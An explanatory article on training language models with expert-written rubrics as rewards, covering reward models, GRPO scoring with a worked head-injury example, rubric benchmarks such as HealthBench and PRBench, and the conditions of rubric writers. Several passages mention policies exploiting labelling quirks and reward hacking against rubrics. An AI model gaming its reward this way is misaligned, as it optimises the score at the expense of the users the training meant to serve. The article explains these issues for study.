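# Expert-written grading rubrics as training rewards for language models

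## How a written rubric becomes a training reward

A grading rubric is a list of statements about an answer, each worth a set number of points. Teachers have long marked essays with such lists, and Han, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement. Since about 2024, AI developers and their data suppliers have paid doctors, lawyers, bankers and scientists to write rubrics for language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each rubric covers a single prompt, a question or request that a user might type. In training, the model answers the prompt, and a second model checks the answer against the rubric. A formula turns the result into a number, the reward, and the training software adjusts the first model to make high-reward answers more likely.

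Expert-written rubrics are meant to bring expert judgment into subjects where no computer program can tell a good answer from a bad one. The expert writes the rubric before training starts. A grading model may then use it to score hundreds of thousands of answers without her, and some of those answers will raise questions the rubric doesn't settle. Each step between the written rubric and the change in the trained model affects how much the outcome depends on her judgment and how much on the grading model's.

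### What reinforcement learning changes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, repeating until the answer ends. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which teaches it a great deal but not how to answer a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how a large model with only this training continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a law on internet gambling. A model with further training gives the name, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

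In some of that further training, developers show the model good answers and train it to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model, called the policy, instead writes its own answers, and each answer receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then changes the policy's internal parameters to make the tokens in highly rewarded answers more probable and those in poorly rewarded answers less probable. According to Lambert, this method teaches the model what a better response looks like, without prescribing a specific one, and which responses to avoid. Over many thousands of prompts, the policy's answers shift towards whatever the reward measures.

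For mathematics, the reward is easy to define. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines it as 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the known correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a computer program, the training software can run a set of tests on it. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name Lambert and his co-workers introduced in 2024, and it has worked very well in both subjects.

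Medical advice can't be checked this way. Suppose a user writes that her father is 78, takes a blood thinner, hit his head an hour ago and feels fine, and asks whether he can wait for tomorrow's appointment. (This case is invented, as are the rubric and the answers to it further on.) There is no correct string to compare an answer with, because two excellent answers may not share a sentence. A poor answer may contain every relevant fact, but in an order that leads the family to stay at home. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) says that an open-ended answer in medicine or science has to combine factual correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and sound reasoning. If a developer checked only whether the answer sends the man to hospital today, the policy would learn to give that instruction without telling the family what to watch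 for on the way.

### Scores learned from human choices

Before rubrics, developers based training rewards on people's choices. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had people with no special expertise compare pairs of short clips of behaviour, in Atari games and simulated robots, and pick the better one. The software learned the tasks from those choices without access to the games' own scoring, and people judged less than 1 per cent of what it did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach some new behaviours. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the technique to text, using paid workers who were given written instructions and about 100 example comparisons.

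The component that makes this practical is the reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number. In the usual recipe, developers start from a copy of a model that can already follow instructions and train it on pairs of answers in which a person has picked the better one, until it tends to give the picked answer the higher number. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the gap between two numbers stands for a probability:

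probability that a person prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

A gap of 1 therefore means the model predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time. Once trained on enough pairs, the reward model can score any number of new answers without human input. Using its scores as the reward in reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that helped make ChatGPT a success.

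Its weakness is that nobody has written down what the number measures. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* already warned that comparisons of similar texts have no unambiguous right answer, and that a policy trained on them has an incentive to exploit quirks in the labelling. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to pick up on length, formatting and the biases of the people who made the choices. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) found in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that some workers who ranked answers to people talking about self-harm had favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other regions. To fix such a problem, a developer often has to collect new labels, and Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. The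 same problem would arise with the head injury if the people who compared the answers did not know that a blood thinner makes a knock on the head more dangerous, because the reward model could not learn this from their choices.

### From general principles to a rubric for one prompt

One response was to replace most of the human comparisons with written principles. For *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. The model to be trained produced two answers to a provocative prompt, and a feedback model picked the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random from the 16. One principle favors the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The team combined 182,831 of these picks with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness and trained a reward model on the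 mixture. The rest of the training was the same as with human feedback.

Besides reducing cost, the 16 sentences were meant to make the training goals easier to understand, since nobody can read tens of thousands of separate labels and work out what they add up to. Crowdworkers also found the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models that had learned from human labels about harm. But general principles give little guidance on how to respond in a particular conversation. When the team trained for too long, the models became harsh towards some users, or answered most provocative prompts with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", which a wise and friendly person might say once but wouldn't keep repeating.

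Mu and colleagues objected that such guidelines leave the AI "a large amount of discretion" in deciding what is harmful. They broke the desired behaviour into small statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as that it contains a short apology or language criticising the user. A grader model estimated the probability that each statement was true. They multiplied each probability by a weight and added the results to the score from an ordinary reward model.

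The researchers had noticed that models are more accurate when they answer narrow questions than when they apply a long policy in one go. Accuracy still depended heavily on the grader, as the smallest one matched the researchers' hand-made labels on 44 per cent of the statements and the largest on 94 per cent. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, against 91.7 for one trained on human feedback, although a model trained for helpfulness alone already scored 95.8.

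This method had most parts of a present-day rubric, but its lists of statements were still general. Three lists, one each for flat refusals, gentle refusals and compliance, covered about 6,700 training conversations, so they could not include details specific to one conversation, such as a man's use of a blood thinner. The researchers fitted the weights to artificial comparisons instead of asking anyone how much each statement should count.

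Lambert places the rise of prompt-specific rubrics in training in late 2024 and 2025, when developers wanted something close to a checkable answer for prompts that have none. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data supplier Scale AI, tested these rubrics on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Models rewarded using a separate list of criteria for each prompt did better than a model rewarded using one fixed list for every prompt. The fixed list had generic entries such as "response is concise", which missed what each question required and the mistakes a model was likely to make in answering it.

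They also compared rubrics with a judge that marks each answer from 1 to 10, using 1,000 held-out prompts from HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained on the 1-to-10 marks scored 23.9 per cent, and a policy trained on the physicians' rubrics for other HealthBench prompts scored 34.8 per cent. Some of that gap may exist because the second policy had trained on the same kind of rubric used in the test. That familiarity matters less on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where training with rubrics written by a model brought a relative gain of up to 7 per cent over training with the 1-to-10 marks.

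The same paper shows that the older method, a checkable reward, is a rubric with a single criterion of weight 1, judged by a program. When a rubric has more criteria, including some that only a reader can judge, a language model has to replace the program.

### From verdicts to a number

Each statement in a rubric is a criterion, and the points attached to it are its weight. Han and colleagues say a rubric's criteria should be written in plain language, explicitly structured, divided into independent units, and checkable by different graders with the same result. In an atomic rubric, the finest-grained kind, the grader decides only whether each criterion is met, not how well.

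Some rubrics use whole numbers as weights, as in the example below. Gunjal and colleagues labeled the criteria and then converted the labels to numbers: 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for a pitfall to avoid. A criterion that describes a fault can have a negative weight, so an answer loses points when it meets that criterion.

Suppose an emergency physician working for a data supplier writes five criteria for grading answers about the man with the head injury. The policy then samples several answers to the same prompt. The answers differ because the software draws each token at random according to its probability. Two of them serve as examples here.

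In answer A, the policy urges the family to take him to an emergency department now. It lists vomiting, confusion and a worsening headache as warning signs, all in plain words, but does not mention the drug. In answer B, it writes that it would be good to have him looked at and names vomiting and confusion. It also tells the family in plain words to note the drug and the time of the last dose, and says that watching him overnight is reasonable if he seems normal.

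The grader, also a language model, receives the prompt, an answer and a criterion, and returns a verdict on whether the answer meets the criterion. Papers also call it the verifier or the judge. Experts don't do this job because it requires too many verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers for every prompt and used rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria. If the grader checks the criteria one by one, a single pass over their 20,000 medical prompts requires between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts.

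Any competent grader should return the same five verdicts on answer A. Graders may differ on answer B, and the table shows the verdicts of a strict grader and a lenient one.

| Criterion (invented) | Weight | Answer A | Answer B, strict grader | Answer B, lenient grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urges emergency assessment today | +10 | met | not met | met |
| Names three warning signs | +5 | met | not met | met |
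| Says to note the drug and the last dose | +3 | not met | met | met |
| Uses plain words | +2 | met | met | met |
| Says waiting is safe if he feels fine | −8 | not met | met | not met |
| Points | | 17 | −3 | 20 |

A formula has to turn each column into one reward. (This is explicit aggregation. Some developers instead show the grader the whole rubric and ask for one overall score, which is implicit aggregation.) The papers mostly use one of two formulas, and since they behave a little differently it helps to give them names. The positive-points formula adds the weights of all criteria that the answer meets, faults included, and divides by the total of the positive weights:

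reward = (sum of the weights of met criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *CoCA* (2026) both use it. The positive weights in the example add up to 10 + 5 + 3 + 2 = 20. Answer A gets 10 + 5 + 2 = 17 points, so its reward is 17/20 = 0.85. Under the strict grader, answer B gets 3 + 2 − 8 = −3 points and a reward of −0.15. Under the lenient grader, it gets all 20 positive points with no deduction, so its reward is 1.00. Dividing by the positive total makes rewards comparable between prompts, because otherwise long rubrics would yield larger numbers than short ones.

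The absolute-weights formula, which Mahmoud and colleagues use, gives points for avoiding a fault as well as for meeting a merit. It divides by the sum of all the weights with their minus signs removed:

reward = (weights of merits met + absolute weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all absolute weights)

Here the divisor is 20 + 8 = 28. Answer A avoids the fault, so it gets 17 + 8 = 25 points and a reward of 25/28 = 0.89. Answer B gets (3 + 2)/28 = 0.18 from the strict grader and 28/28 = 1.00 from the lenient one. This reward always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the positive-points formula can give a bad enough answer a negative reward.

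Other papers compute the same two sums in different ways. Gunjal and colleagues word every pitfall as something the answer avoids and give it a positive weight, which amounts to the absolute-weights formula. One of the comparison methods in *RuACT* (2026) makes the same reversal by replacing the verdict on a negative criterion with one minus that verdict. *MetaRubric* (2026) also has a version with no negative weights, but it subtracts an offset for the criteria scored in reverse. In the example, with the fault as the reversed criterion, answer A gets (25 − 8)/20, or 0.85 again.

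For any one prompt, both formulas rank the answers in the same order. In this example, multiplying a reward under the positive-points formula by 20, adding 8 and dividing the result by 28 gives the reward under the absolute-weights formula. An empty answer meets no criterion, so it scores 0 under the positive-points formula. The absolute-weights formula gives it 8/28, or 0.29, because it avoids every penalty. Under both formulas, the empty answer scores higher than answer B does with the strict grader, whose score for B is −0.15 under the positive-points formula.

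Both formulas also discard information about which criteria a response met. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) points out that different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward. With these weights, naming three warning signs (5 points) earns as much as covering the drug in plain words (3 + 2 points).

### Comparing answers within a group

A reward of 0.85 does not by itself tell the training software whether to make an answer more likely. That depends on what the policy usually manages on the same prompt. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, estimated the usual level with an extra model, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method under the name of group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy samples a group of answers to one prompt, 64 of them in DeepSeek's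 own experiment, and the group's average reward serves as the standard of comparison. Each answer's advantage is its distance from that average, in units of the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and answers that score below it less likely. The scores can come from any source. DeepSeek used a trained reward model, but checking answers for correctness or grading them with a rubric also works. Most of the papers on rubric rewards cited here use GRPO.

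Suppose the group contains only answers A and B, with rewards from the positive-points formula. With the strict grader, the rewards are 0.85 for A and −0.15 for B. Each is 0.50 from the average of 0.35, and the standard deviation is also 0.50, so A has an advantage of +1 and B has −1. The policy therefore learns to write more answers like A. With the lenient grader, the rewards are 0.85 and 1.00. Each is 0.075 from the average of 0.925, and the standard deviation is also 0.075, so A now has −1 and B has +1. The physician's text and the two answers are the same as before, but the policy now learns to write more answers like B, which tell families that watching him overnight is reasonable.

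The absolute-weights formula gives the same four advantages because dividing by the standard deviation cancels any linear conversion. The division also enlarges small reward gaps relative to large ones, most of all in a group of two, where gaps of 1.00 and 0.15 give advantages of the same size. The lenient grader's narrow preference for B therefore pushes the policy as hard as the strict grader's wide preference for A. *CoCA* omits the division to avoid giving outsized weight to groups with nearly equal rewards. Without it, the advantages are +0.50 and −0.50 with the strict grader, and −0.075 and +0.075 with the lenient one, which still pushes the policy in the wrong direction but with only about a seventh of the force. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero under either method and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

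The advantage then enters the update of the policy. For every token in an answer, the software computes the ratio between the token's probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the answer. GRPO maximises, averaged over tokens and answers,

min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × (distance from a reference model)

where the clipped ratio cannot leave a narrow band, from 0.8 to 1.2 in a typical setting. An answer with a positive advantage improves this quantity as its tokens become more probable, but only until they are 1.2 times as probable as before; after that the software gains nothing by pushing further on the same sample. For a negative advantage the floor of 0.8 has the same effect in the other direction. The last term penalises the policy for drifting away from the model it started as, and β sets how much that matters.

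During training, the policy receives the prompt but not the rubric, so the physician's five criteria affect it only through one number per answer. As *CoCA* points out, all tokens in an answer share the same advantage, whichever criterion they helped to meet or miss. With the lenient grader, the dangerous sentence about watching him overnight becomes more probable along with the useful sentence about the drug. With the strict grader, both become less probable. Training can separate the two sentences only over many samples, some of which contain one without the other.

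Answer B scores higher than answer A only if the grader gives three lenient verdicts. One is a counting error, accepting two warning signs as three. The other two depend on how the grader reads "urges" and "safe", which the rubric leaves undefined. If the grader is lenient on only two of the three, B gets at most 15 points and a reward of 0.75, and A stays ahead. Leniency matters more in a larger group, because an answer has to beat only the average. If A and B were in a group of 16 with an average reward of 0.5, the lenient readings of "urges" and "safe" would be enough to put B above the average and make the policy more likely to write it again, even if the grader counted the warning signs correctly.

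## What the experts write, and under what conditions

If the physician's first criterion had read "tells the family to go to an emergency department today and offers no alternative", a lenient grader would have found it harder to give answer B its points. How much of her judgment the policy learns depends on what she writes in the rubric, which in turn depends on the rules she follows, the people who check her work and the time she has.

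### What a rubric asks of its author

A rubric written by someone with professional training in the subject is one of several forms in which developers buy expert judgment. The other forms require different work from the expert and support different amounts of model training.

A demonstration is an expert's own answer to a prompt, which the model learns to imitate. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, a project that supplied OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer doctoral-level questions, at about two hours a question, or about $200 an answer. One question was how to test thousands of genetic variants linked to coronary artery disease for under $50,000. Each demonstration gives the developer one good answer for the model to learn from, but no direct way to score a different answer that the model writes.

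For a preference label, the expert only picks the better of two answers. This takes far less time than writing a rubric, and the choice helps to score answers to any prompt, but the label does not record the expert's reason. A doctor who prefers answer A because answer B understates the danger gives the same label as a doctor who prefers A for its layout.

General principles cover the most cases but leave the details of each one to the model that applies them. In *Constitutional AI*, the feedback model used each principle for about 11,400 choices on average.

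An expert writes a rubric for a single prompt, as she would a demonstration, but the rubric can be reused because it has to fit answers that nobody has written yet. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in a pass. In *Rubricon*, a study from the company Handshake AI, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) made eight passes over 1,204 prompts from HealthBench. A developer who combined these settings would use each rubric to grade 128 answers, and a rubric with 20 criteria would yield 2,560 verdicts. The rubric can't be reused for other prompts, so one written for a question about a head injury can't grade advice about a child's fever.

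Foreseeing good and bad answers is also a different skill from giving a good answer. HealthBench contains both rubrics and human-written answers, and Tkachenko and colleagues found that these answers do not score highly on the rubrics. Perhaps doctors leave things out of their replies that they would list if asked what a reply should contain, or perhaps the rubrics require more than a good reply needs. We can't tell which from the scores alone, but either way, training a policy on the rubrics would teach it to give a different kind of answer than training it on the human-written answers.

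### HealthBench, PRBench and ProfBench

Three public collections give the best view of how experts write rubrics, the largest being OpenAI's *HealthBench*. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), which covers law and finance, Scale AI recruited 182 professionals. For *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA commissioned a small set of very long tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting.

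| Set | Experts | Prompts | Criteria | Criteria per prompt | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | physicians | 5,000 | 48,562 | about 10 on average | a weight for each criterion |
| PRBench | 182 in law and finance | 1,100 | 19,356 | 10 to 30 | whole numbers from −10 to +10, without 0 |
| ProfBench | 38 in four fields | 80 | 2,448 | 15 to 59 | Critical, Major, Minor or Additional |

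The HealthBench criteria cover accuracy, communication and awareness of context, among other things. Tkachenko and colleagues say such a set of criteria can require hundreds of physicians or bankers.

The lawyers who contributed to PRBench had an American law degree or its equivalent abroad, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years in the profession. They wrote questions that they or their clients would really ask, and the instructions discouraged exam-style questions. For about 30 per cent of the prompts, the expert first held a conversation of up to ten turns with an open model, and the rubric applied only to the last answer.

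Each criterion had to be correct, cover a single aspect of the answer, and contain everything a reader needs to apply it. Most readers had to be able to agree on whether an answer meets it. Together, the criteria had to describe a perfect answer without counting the same mistake twice. Each criterion was worded as the presence of something good or bad, never as its absence.

Experts set each weight by first choosing one of six levels of importance and then a number within it. "Critically important" allows 8 to 10 points, "important" 4 to 7 and "slightly important" 1 to 3, and the three levels for faults use the same ranges in negative points. Choosing the level first was meant to make the weights more consistent, but one "important" criterion can still count almost twice as much as another. Lawyers used the extreme weights more often than finance experts did, which may reflect the subject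 or only the habits of the people involved.

In one sample from the law set, a defence lawyer in New Hampshire asks for the best pretrial strategy for a client who stood in his driveway and filmed a police officer after a warrantless search. Prosecutors have charged the client with wiretapping because the video has sound. The rubric has more than 20 criteria. One, worth 10 points, begins "The response cites Glik v. Cunniffe", a 2011 federal appeals court decision, and a grader could check that with a text search. Another, worth 7 points, is met if the response "infers that a driveway is often a location that is publicly visible". This criterion describes a step of legal reasoning, that the case depends partly on where the man stood, and a grader has to recognise that step even if the response words it differently.

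The author marked a third criterion "critically detrimental", the level for severe errors: "The response mentions pretrial motions or defenses such as suppression of evidence". Presumably the author wanted to penalise stock lists of motions that do nothing against the wiretapping charge, but the criterion doesn't include a reason, and a layman might expect such a mention to help because the question is about strategy before trial. The grader doesn't need the reason to apply the criterion, so a lawyer's judgment can determine thousands of verdicts she never sees. If she was wrong, or if the penalty also catches a good answer that mentions suppression in passing, the grader will repeat the mistake.

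The experts also sometimes break the rules. In a finance rubric about keeping a bank's liquid reserves above the legal minimum, the expert gave 10 points to an answer that "states all 4 of the following steps". This criterion combines four requirements, so an answer with three of the steps scores the same on it as an answer with none.

A second expert reviewed and edited each PRBench rubric and returned comments to its author, software tested the criteria against the writing rules, and staff read a random subset. Finally, an expert who had not written the task marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree" and gave a short reason. These experts agreed with 93.9 per cent of the criteria. The other 6.1 per cent comes to about 1,200 criteria across the whole set, or roughly one per prompt.

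This is good evidence that the criteria are seldom plainly wrong, but much weaker evidence that another expert would have written the same rubric, because agreeing with a sensible statement is easier than thinking of it. The experts judged whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant, which does not cover its weight. A reader who goes through a rubric line by line may also never notice what is missing.

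ProfBench required far more time for each prompt, at 10 to 20 hours per task. Its data supplier tested and interviewed the candidates. Consultants, for instance, generally needed two years at one of seven named firms or four years elsewhere. Each expert wrote a task that she might give a junior colleague and that required a report of several pages. She then wrote the rubric, justified every criterion, and graded three models' answers against it. A reviewer with long experience in the field had to approve each stage before she could continue. Nobody could contribute more than five tasks. Wang and colleagues prohibited the use of language models at every stage and report that the supplier's pay often exceeded the hourly rate of full-time jobs in these professions.

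The reviewers marked 41.4 per cent of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. In a quantum physics task, several criteria used variables defined only in an earlier criterion, and the reviewer asked the author to repeat the definitions in each one. The grader receives only one criterion and the answer, without the other criteria or the prompt, so experts have to include in each criterion the context they could leave out when writing for a colleague.

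In ProfBench, 62.9 per cent of the criteria concern reasoning, 34.1 per cent concern finding the right information, and 3 per cent concern style. The full list of requirements for authors and reviewers is not public, because part of it is the supplier's confidential business information.

Tkachenko and colleagues read through many rubrics in each candidate set when looking for expert rubrics to serve as a standard for automatically written ones. They kept ProfBench's physics, finance and consulting tasks but, despite this much review, dropped chemistry, citing "vague or hedged criteria and inconsistent numerical-precision requirements". This is one team's judgment, not a measured error rate, but a sample chemistry task printed by Wang and colleagues shows how precision requirements can go wrong.

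The task starts from 100 ml of a solution with 0.5 moles of acetic acid and 0.1 moles of formic acid per litre. A chemist gradually adds sodium hydroxide, a base, at 0.5 moles per litre. Question 4 asks how much base brings the mixture to pH 7, and question 6 asks how much neutralises both acids. The mixture holds 0.06 moles of acid, so the answer to question 6 is 0.06/0.5 = 0.12 litres. For question 4, the expert accepts 0.11938 litres, plus or minus 0.001, a range that includes 0.12. An answer that gives the volume for complete neutralisation instead of neutral pH, a typical beginner's mistake, would therefore still meet the criterion. The two volumes differ by about half a millilitre, but the pH differs by two units, since another criterion in the same rubric puts the pH after neutralisation at 9.05, plus or minus 0.05. Although the expert gave the target for question 4 to five significant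 figures, the tolerance is too wide to test whether a model can distinguish the two points.

### Writing rubrics for a data company

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) describe rubric work at their employer, the commercial supplier Surge AI. Surge had experts write rubrics of 10 to 40 criteria each for 1,000 training prompts and 75 test prompts, mostly office tasks such as business writing and scheduling.

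Rubric writers at Surge start by reading several models' answers and restating in their own words what the user wants and why. In one example, a user asks for help with his Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article he is reading in Spanish. A writer who took the request literally would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary, and a policy trained on her rubric would learn to ignore the context. After restating the request, the writer drafts the criteria, a second expert reviews them, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

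Surge adds a step that Akyürek and colleagues and Wang and colleagues do not describe. The rubric writer grades a reference answer by hand and checks whether the grading model returns the same verdict. If it doesn't, she looks for ambiguity in her wording and revises it. She then edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes and checks that the model's verdict changes too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the model counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The writer specified poetic alliteration, the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words, and the model's verdicts then matched hers on both the original and the edited answer.

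In that case the new wording is closer to what she meant. The procedure has a drawback when her meaning is hard to reword. Mehta and colleagues advise rubric writers to break up a criterion that is too broad to grade reliably into concrete parts. A physician who wants the answer to "sound as worried as the situation deserves" would have to replace this with two or three signs of worry that the grader can spot, and a clumsy answer can show all of them. She still writes the rubric, but what the grader can assess reliably limits which of her judgments she can include.

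Surge also chooses prompts by how well models answer them. Training compares the rewards of a group of answers to the same prompt, so the policy learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers earn the same reward. The prompt writers therefore adjust the difficulty until strong models succeed only some of the time. In June 2026, the best model met every criterion on 40.4 per cent of the 75 test prompts. Wang and colleagues likewise wanted tasks that the strongest models of July 2025 would fail.

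Josh Dzieza spoke to dozens of the people who do this work for a March 2026 report in The Verge and New York Magazine. In the supply chain he describes, some people write rubrics and others grade them. In a passage reproduced in Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026), a company announces new tasks at seven in the evening, to the workers' relief. One worker asks how long the tasks will last, and another asks whether he can sleep. Nobody answers, and they trade tips on staying awake.

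Earnings vary widely. In an extract from his piece chosen by Longreads, a site that recommends long articles, Dzieza mentions a playwright who made $10,000 a month, and a chemist who also found paid work demonstrating poker and singing. He says each job lasts only until the machines can imitate the skill. In another Longreads extract, a screenwriter named Fowler describes typing rubrics into Airtable, an online database, and queuing on a round-the-clock video call to discuss a task with a reviewer. Between February and April 2026, four platforms hired and dismissed her on seven projects, always abruptly. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for such work, replied that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change".

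Abruptly dismissing an expert affects the rubric as well as its author. If a question comes up in training about what she meant by "safe", the only person who can answer it may have lost access to the project weeks earlier. ProfBench's supplier kept one author on each task from the first idea to the graded answers, and allowed several rounds with a reviewer.

Experts whose work arrives in the evening and can end without warning also have a reason to hurry, and a chatbot can draft a rubric in seconds. If an expert uses one, the label "expert-written" may mislead the buyer.

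Suppose the emergency physician asks a chatbot to draft criteria for the head injury, deletes two, corrects a third and submits the rest. She has read and approved every line, so in that sense the criteria are hers, but the topics came from the chatbot. If its draft leaves out the time of the last dose, she has to notice the gap under time pressure, in a list that looks complete. An expert who starts from an empty page has to ask herself what matters in this case, a question she can easily skip when she starts from a draft.

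The choice of prompts makes this worse. Suppliers select prompts that strong models handle badly, so a chatbot that helps with the rubric may well have the same weakness. An expert short of time would then be relying on the model for the knowledge the client is paying her to supply.

Reviewers would have trouble catching an expert who used a chatbot to write criteria. PRBench's checks test whether a criterion is sound, and a chatbot can write a sound one. ProfBench bans the use of language models, but a reader of the finished rubric can't tell whether the expert complied, and an expert with little time has more reason not to. When a data supplier sells rubrics as expert-written, a buyer can be fairly sure that a qualified person approved the text, but the label alone doesn't show that she came up with the criteria.

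### Rubrics for testing and rubrics for training

A rubric that a client uses to test a finished model looks the same as one used to train the next model, but much more has been published about testing. Akyürek and colleagues document PRBench only as a test. They scored 20 models with it, kept some prompts private to detect models that had seen the public ones, and offered the criteria to others for future work on rewards. Wang and colleagues also document ProfBench only as a test and withhold half of it for the same reason, although they see rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to subjects without checkable answers.

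OpenAI published HealthBench to evaluate models, and outside researchers such as Gunjal and colleagues later used its rubrics as rewards. Surge wrote its 1,000 training rubrics as rewards from the start. Mehta and colleagues report that a small open model trained on them met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on prompts it had not seen. Surge sells expert data, so it has an interest in that result.

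These experiments show that expert rubrics can work as rewards, but they trained small open models, and the evidence that commercial chatbots are trained this way is weaker. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI used general lists of statements written by the company's own researchers. The Information's report on OpenAI concerns expert answers, not rubrics. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models had the best ProfBench score at every price, and suggested that the company had a head start in "rubric-style data" such as HealthBench. The scores would be consistent with OpenAI training on expert rubrics, but equally consistent with its models simply being better at long reports.

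## Hard cases, and who decides them

An answer is a hard case when the rubric doesn't determine what grade it deserves, even if one expert carefully wrote the rubric and another carefully reviewed it. The scoring formula still gives the answer a score, and the training software uses that score like any other.

### Four ways a rubric can leave a grade open

An answer may only partly fit a criterion's wording. Suppose that in answer A the policy tells the family to call a medical helpline now instead of taking the man to an emergency department. The physician's first criterion gives 10 points to an answer that "urges emergency assessment today". A helpline nurse would assess him by asking questions, but she couldn't scan his head. The physician could probably tell us whether she meant to count a phone assessment, but her wording allows both readings.

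Two criteria may also conflict. Suppose the daughter doesn't know which of her father's tablets is the blood thinner. To help her note the right one, the policy has to list names such as apixaban, rivaroxaban and warfarin, which earns the 3 points for the drug but loses the 2 for plain words. An otherwise complete answer therefore gets 18 points with the list and 17 without it. But the physician set those weights by asking how much each criterion matters, and may never have considered which should take priority when they conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example without weights. A user feels tired and can't concentrate, and a good reply should be accurate, refer him to experts and reduce his anxiety. Depending on how a judge ranks these aims, the best reply warns of a possible brain tumour, cheerfully sends him to a doctor, or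 tells him to relax and get some sleep.

The rubric may not cover a serious error. Suppose the policy adds a sentence to answer A advising the family to give him ibuprofen for the bruise. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in someone on a blood thinner, so the physician would want to mark the answer far down. But none of her criteria mentions painkillers, so the answer keeps its 17 points and its reward of 0.85. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a similar example, in which a formula for predicting cinema visits doesn't account for a broken leg.

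Finally, experts may disagree. Suppose the man hit his head four days ago and has felt well since. One emergency physician might still send him to hospital today because of his age and the drug, while another might accept an appointment tomorrow. If the first physician wrote the rubric, it is clear enough for any competent grader to apply, but it records only one side of the dispute, and a reader can't tell that there was another.

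Better wording removes some of these doubts but can leave gaps in what the rubric covers. The criterion "names three warning signs" doesn't settle whether tiredness counts. Gunjal and colleagues recommend writing criteria that anyone can judge without specialist knowledge, so the physician might list the accepted signs: vomiting, confusion, a worsening headache and drowsiness. The grader then needs no medical knowledge, but an answer that names vomiting, confusion and a seizure gets no credit, although a seizure is as alarming as anything on the list. The grader will return this wrong verdict without any sign of difficulty.

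### Hart's scorer

Legal philosophers were arguing about this problem long before AI developers. The best-known account is H. L. A. Hart's chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart considers a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a motor car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle or roller skates. There are reasons on both sides and no settled usage, so whoever applies the rule has to make "something in the nature of a choice between open alternatives". Rules of interpretation can narrow the doubt, but they also contain general words that need interpreting.

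Hart thinks more detail wouldn't solve this, because people who make rules can't foresee every combination of facts, and so their own aims are partly unformed. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet matters more than motor cars, but not whether it matters more than a child's electric toy car, because nobody had thought of one. If we asked them afterwards what they had meant, they would have to decide then. The physician may be in the same position over the drug names. One way to avoid such choices is to fix a word's meaning for every future case, as her list of four warning signs does, but Hart objects that this settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

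Hart still thinks that rules have content. He compares a judge to the official scorer of a cricket match, whose rulings are final, so in one sense the score is whatever the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has a core of settled meaning, and a scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts. If such mistakes become frequent enough and the players accept them, they are no longer playing cricket but a game Hart calls "scorer's discretion", which has no rule except the scorer's choice.

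Of the lenient verdicts on answer B, the one based on a miscount of the warning signs was plainly wrong. The one based on a loose reading of "urges" was closer to a borderline case, where the text doesn't show that the verdict is wrong. Both affect the reward in the same way, and no one contests either one during training.

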